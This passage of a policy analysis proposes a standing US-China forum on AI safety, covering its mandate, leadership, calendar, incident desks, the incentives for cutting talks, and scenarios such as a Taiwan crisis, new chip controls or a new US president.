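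Hidden cheating is a more serious problem for AI than open withdrawal, because inspectors have nothing like a warship's tonnage to measure. Withdrawal is easier to guard against. The naval treaty required two years' notice before a country could leave. An AI agreement could require a few months' notice and let developers keep the staff and computers they would need to resume work quickly.

### Pacing the frontier

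Shortly before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, proposed a more ambitious agenda. It wanted the two governments to discuss slowing frontier development and to produce five results:

1. A "red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. A definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require steps to slow development in future.
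3. A working group, with a date for its next meeting, on how each side uses testing and restrictions to control the pace of development.
4. A joint declaration that developers should publish the latest research on alignment and control, meaning ways to make AI systems do what people intend and to contain those that don't.
5. A joint statement by Trump and Xi about misalignment and loss of control.

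The September summit produced a date for more talks and an agreement to create something like the red phone, but no joint statement and nothing about pacing. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Bessent had dismissed a pause, saying the Chinese would not pause.

The five proposals differ greatly in how much trust they need. Publishing research on alignment and control needs almost none. The United States might benefit even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build the methods into open models used worldwide. A promise to slow down needs much more trust, because keeping it would be dangerous if the other side secretly sped up.

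The think tank argues that self-interest can replace trust. It suggests that the Chinese Communist Party has reason to fear an American company rushing out a model that causes chaos in China. But that fear gives Beijing a reason to want American companies to slow down without giving it one to slow Chinese ones.

The working group could also get stuck on definitions, since Chinese experts use "loss of control" in many different ways. It would probably do better to start with the rules each country already has. In the Chinese business magazine Caixin in November, Gilad Abiri proposed a similar topic for the next stage of the Dialogue: what developers must do before they release a system.

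### Learning about the other side

Some former American officials think the talks are worthwhile even if they produce no agreement. Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She said that talking is how Americans find out where China's AI is going and what its "successes and failures" are.

Learning about a rival requires neither trust nor verification, so it can justify almost any dialogue. But if both sides send delegates to collect information and give none away, the delegates will soon have nothing to collect.

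### Proposals from Tsinghua and Fudan

Chinese scholars' proposals are mostly practical. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, recommends a joint technical working group that meets regularly and emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. She also wants researchers to be able to take part without fearing that doing so will make future travel or academic exchanges harder.

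In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets out three principles: reciprocity, a limited scope, and openness to the Global South. She warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Three of her colleagues argue in Fudan's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) that the "procedural value of communication" is greater when the conditions for broad cooperation are missing.

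None of this would need much verification, but some of it depends on political conditions that Washington is unlikely to meet, such as Xiao's request for no new restrictions just before a round of talks. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI dialogues. That test links the dialogue to chip policy, and Washington did badly on it in November. If Beijing adopted the test, one decision by the Commerce Department or Congress could discredit the forum.

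China also needs to publish a clear agenda for the Dialogue. Xiao acknowledges that Beijing has not done so, which leaves Americans to suggest most of the topics.

Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The best starting point is therefore parallel action, with the two governments obliged only to notify each other of incidents. The forum could also have experts study how to verify limits, without committing either government to accept those limits.

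### Choosing the mandate and the people

A standing forum needs a written list of what it will and won't discuss. Brookings would exclude chip controls, pressure on China to restrict its open models, and Chinese access to American models. McGuire also wants chips kept out, so advocates of pressure and advocates of exchange agree on that exclusion. But delegates will raise excluded subjects unless they can take their complaints elsewhere, such as to the trade consultations.

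Choosing who leads is harder. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test models are usually not the people with power. The report attributes the end of the Geneva talks to this gap, as generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them for the American side. It says leaders' endorsement without capable agencies "produces a channel rather than a process".

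In Washington, Bessent has Trump's confidence, but his staff is small, and R Street says the Treasury "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". The government's main testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Five leading American developers let CAISI evaluate their models, but it cannot block a release. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, so putting Commerce in the lead would not separate safety from trade. The State Department's arms control bureau has experience with strategic stability, though Asia Society doubts that an arms control approach suits a technology with such large commercial interests.

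China has no single equivalent of CAISI. Its internet regulator approves AI services for public release, while much of the expertise is in institutes that belong to the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which does not itself test models. One member, the Beijing Academy of AI, is on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward. The Shanghai AI Laboratory looks like a better partner. Singer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results of the laboratory's tests for extreme risks similar to his own company's.

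The simplest solution is to give each side a senior sponsor with access to the president and a technical deputy who runs the work. Brookings also proposes pairing senior officials with experts, so that each delegation meets counterparts who do the same job.

Technical working groups could then meet without waiting for the sponsors. Asia Society thinks biological, chemical and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to start, since both governments fear the spread of such knowledge. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The agency is very unlikely to show those tests to China, but it has also helped Anthropic develop software that recognises dangerous nuclear questions. Other American developers are learning the method through an industry body, which makes it a more realistic subject for talks.

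### Dates, offices and secrecy

The two governments have so far arranged their AI meetings around summits and trade talks. With a fixed calendar, a missed meeting would be more obvious, and neither government would have to ask for the next one. However, a fixed calendar would conflict with Xiao's request for restraint before each round. If the forum met four times a year and both governments avoided new restrictions for 30 days before each meeting, they would be unable to impose any for 120 days, or about a third of the year. Washington would be unlikely to agree to that. The accusations of copying and the November chip rule both came less than two weeks before planned talks. The forum would therefore have to meet even when new restrictions had just been imposed.

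The forum also needs staff to keep records and prepare meetings. A large international secretariat would alarm an American government that fears global regulators, so a small office of career staff in each capital is more realistic. A neutral country could serve as a backup host.

Proposals differ on how to bring in companies' expertise. The Center for American Progress would put companies in the working group, while Singer would have the US government work closely with developers to prevent leaks, taking their commercial interests into account. Singer's approach is less risky at first. Companies could brief their own government and attend sessions when both sides invite them.

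Confidentiality rules should protect participants as well as secrets. The governments could publish agendas and agreed definitions but keep technical discussions private. They could also promise in writing not to refuse anyone a visa for taking part. Nobody could check a promise not to exploit what the other side reveals, so the only dependable protection is not to disclose weaknesses that a rival could use.

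The last design choice is what happens when officials stop talking. Project Syndicate argued in 2024 that unofficial channels could achieve much more than the official dialogue, because politics would continue to limit the latter. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) counted at least eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI since 2022 and called for more technical experts to take part. Camp and Bachman, who work at Sandia National Laboratories, suggest that American national laboratories host such talks. Sandia has the technical knowledge, but it works for the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, so many Chinese scientists might find it hard to accept an invitation.

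Camp and Bachman also suggest that Washington work with Britain and Japan if cooperation with China becomes impossible. This could produce good international standards, but it would not reveal what Chinese developers were doing. A private US-China group is the better fallback for the forum, and the governments should choose the group before they need it.

### When does a government cut a channel?

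When a government considers suspending a channel for talks, it weighs the signal this would send against the value it would lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the signal is worth 15 and the channel is worth 2 a month. A 12-month suspension would lose the government 24, so it would keep the channel. If the channel were worth only 1 a month, the loss would be 12, and the government would suspend it. The break-even value is 1.25 a month.

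The expected length of the cut matters too. A government that expects to return after six months loses only 12 by cutting a channel worth 2 a month, so it will now cut the valuable channel as well. An easy way back therefore reduces what a government loses by walking out. It is probably still worth having, because governments that find it hard to return may stay away for years.

A side deciding whether to leave weighs only the channel's value to itself. If the channel is worth 3 a month to Washington and 1 to Beijing, Beijing will still cut it. Doing so may even send a stronger signal, since Washington would mind more. China's suspension of the climate talks in 2022 fits this pattern.

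This is a problem for the common advice to start with something easy. George Chen of The Asia Group, quoted by Ng, said of US-China trade that starting with a relatively easy subject can show results and build trust. The AI equivalent would be a forum on child protection and job retraining. Hardly anyone would object to it, but each country can handle most of those problems alone, so neither would lose much by cancelling it. Cancelling it would still make headlines if the presidents had announced it at a summit, so a forum on harmless topics can be the easiest to sacrifice.

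A channel worth only 1 a month does survive if the forum gets so little publicity that cutting it sends a signal worth only 5. Governments that want to start with harmless topics should therefore keep the forum quiet, or add something they would miss if it ended, such as the incident channel.

A forum can also give governments something to cancel in protest that is less valuable than the incident desk. Suppose that cancelling the sponsors' meeting alone sends a signal worth 12, and that the meeting is worth 0.5 a month, or 6 over a year. A government that cancels it for a year gains a net 6. Closing the incident desk as well would add only 3 to the signal and lose another 24 in value, so the government has a strong reason to leave the desk open.

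### A sample design

The design below puts these choices together. The time limits are illustrative.

| Feature | Choice |
|---|---|
| Topics | Serious AI incidents, misuse by non-state groups, testing before release, loss of control |
| Exclusions | Chips, copying accusations, limits on open models and access to unreleased models |
| Leadership | The current sponsors, Bessent and Vice-Premier He, or their successors; a technical deputy on each side runs the work |
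| Working groups | One each on incidents, testing methods and research on verification |
| Calendar | Sponsors meet twice a year and working groups every six weeks; after a cancellation, the deputies must propose a new date within 60 days |
| Offices | A 24-hour incident desk and a small career staff in each capital; Switzerland or Singapore as reserve host |
| Companies | They brief their own government and attend sessions when both sides invite them |
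| Confidentiality | The governments publish agendas and agreed terms, and keep technical details private |
| Fallback | A Track 2 group that already has the unclassified papers and meets within 60 days of a suspension |

#### A Taiwan crisis

If Washington approves the arms sales to Taiwan that it has been holding back, the military talks would be an obvious target for Beijing to cut in protest. Those talks have expanded. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and that a maritime safety group met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20. But the two militaries have still not completed the memorandum that Beijing announced in September, partly because American officials disagree about it.

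Beijing might suspend the AI forum at the same time. Under the sample design, it could cancel the sponsors' meeting, a visible step that would do it little harm. The working groups would probably stop for some months too, because Chinese experts would find it hard to fly to Washington during an official protest. The incident desks would have a good chance of staying open, and the Track 2 group could keep comparing test methods. After 60 days, the deputies would have to propose a new date, which would let either government return without appearing to give in.

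The design would offer much less protection in a blockade or an exchange of fire. If the signal from a complete break were worth 40, a government would close even the channel worth 24 over a year. The incident desks would also be most needed then, because each side would be quick to treat a stray AI agent in a military network as an attack. This need might persuade the two governments to keep the desks open, but a mandate can't guarantee that they would.

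#### More chip controls

The next round of chip controls may be only weeks away. UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress*, which summarises a report by the South China Morning Post, says Congress plans to add several measures to this month's defence bill. They would strengthen congressional oversight of chip licences for China, track licensed chips, and stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through cloud services.

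Under the sample design, Beijing would take its complaint to the trade consultations and the deputies would continue their work. The deputies do not negotiate trade, which helps, but their sponsors do, and an angry He Lifeng could tell his deputy to stop cooperating. Most likely, the meetings would continue and the Chinese experts would share less.

Quiet periods would not help here, because a president cannot make Congress wait for a convenient date. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) that Congress can complicate China policy through hearings and investigations, although Trump's preferences will still matter. She adds that Beijing faces more uncertainty, but within limits.

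A restriction on the participants themselves would damage the forum more than one on chips. If Washington put the Shanghai AI Laboratory on the Entity List, American experts might need a licence to discuss some technical subjects with it. The forum should have a standing exemption for its meetings. The Commerce Department created a similar exemption in 2022 for companies on the list that help write international standards.

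#### A new American president

The previous change of president is the best evidence on this shock. The Geneva channel did not survive it, nor did the State Department post whose holder had helped lead the American delegation, but the AI Safety Institute continued under a new name and with a different emphasis. This suggests that the forum would be safer in a career technical office than under a White House team or a special envoy.

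Such an office could still face political interference. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, four days after he started because he had worked for Anthropic. Two months later, according to Asia Society, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented an executive order. Congress could give the incident desk its own budget and legal duties, which would make it harder for a new president to let it close through neglect.

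Under the sample design, the two governments would have set dates for 2029 before the new president took office in January. A working group of career staff could meet that spring even if nobody had appointed a sponsor. The new president could still cancel the forum, but would have to make that decision, whereas in 2025 the Trump administration could let the dialogue lapse by not scheduling the second round.

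A successor might also want more from the forum than it was designed to provide. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, calls on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. A president who agreed with her would want reciprocal limits, and Beijing would want to know how anyone could check them. By then, the working group on verification would have had more than two years to look for an answer.
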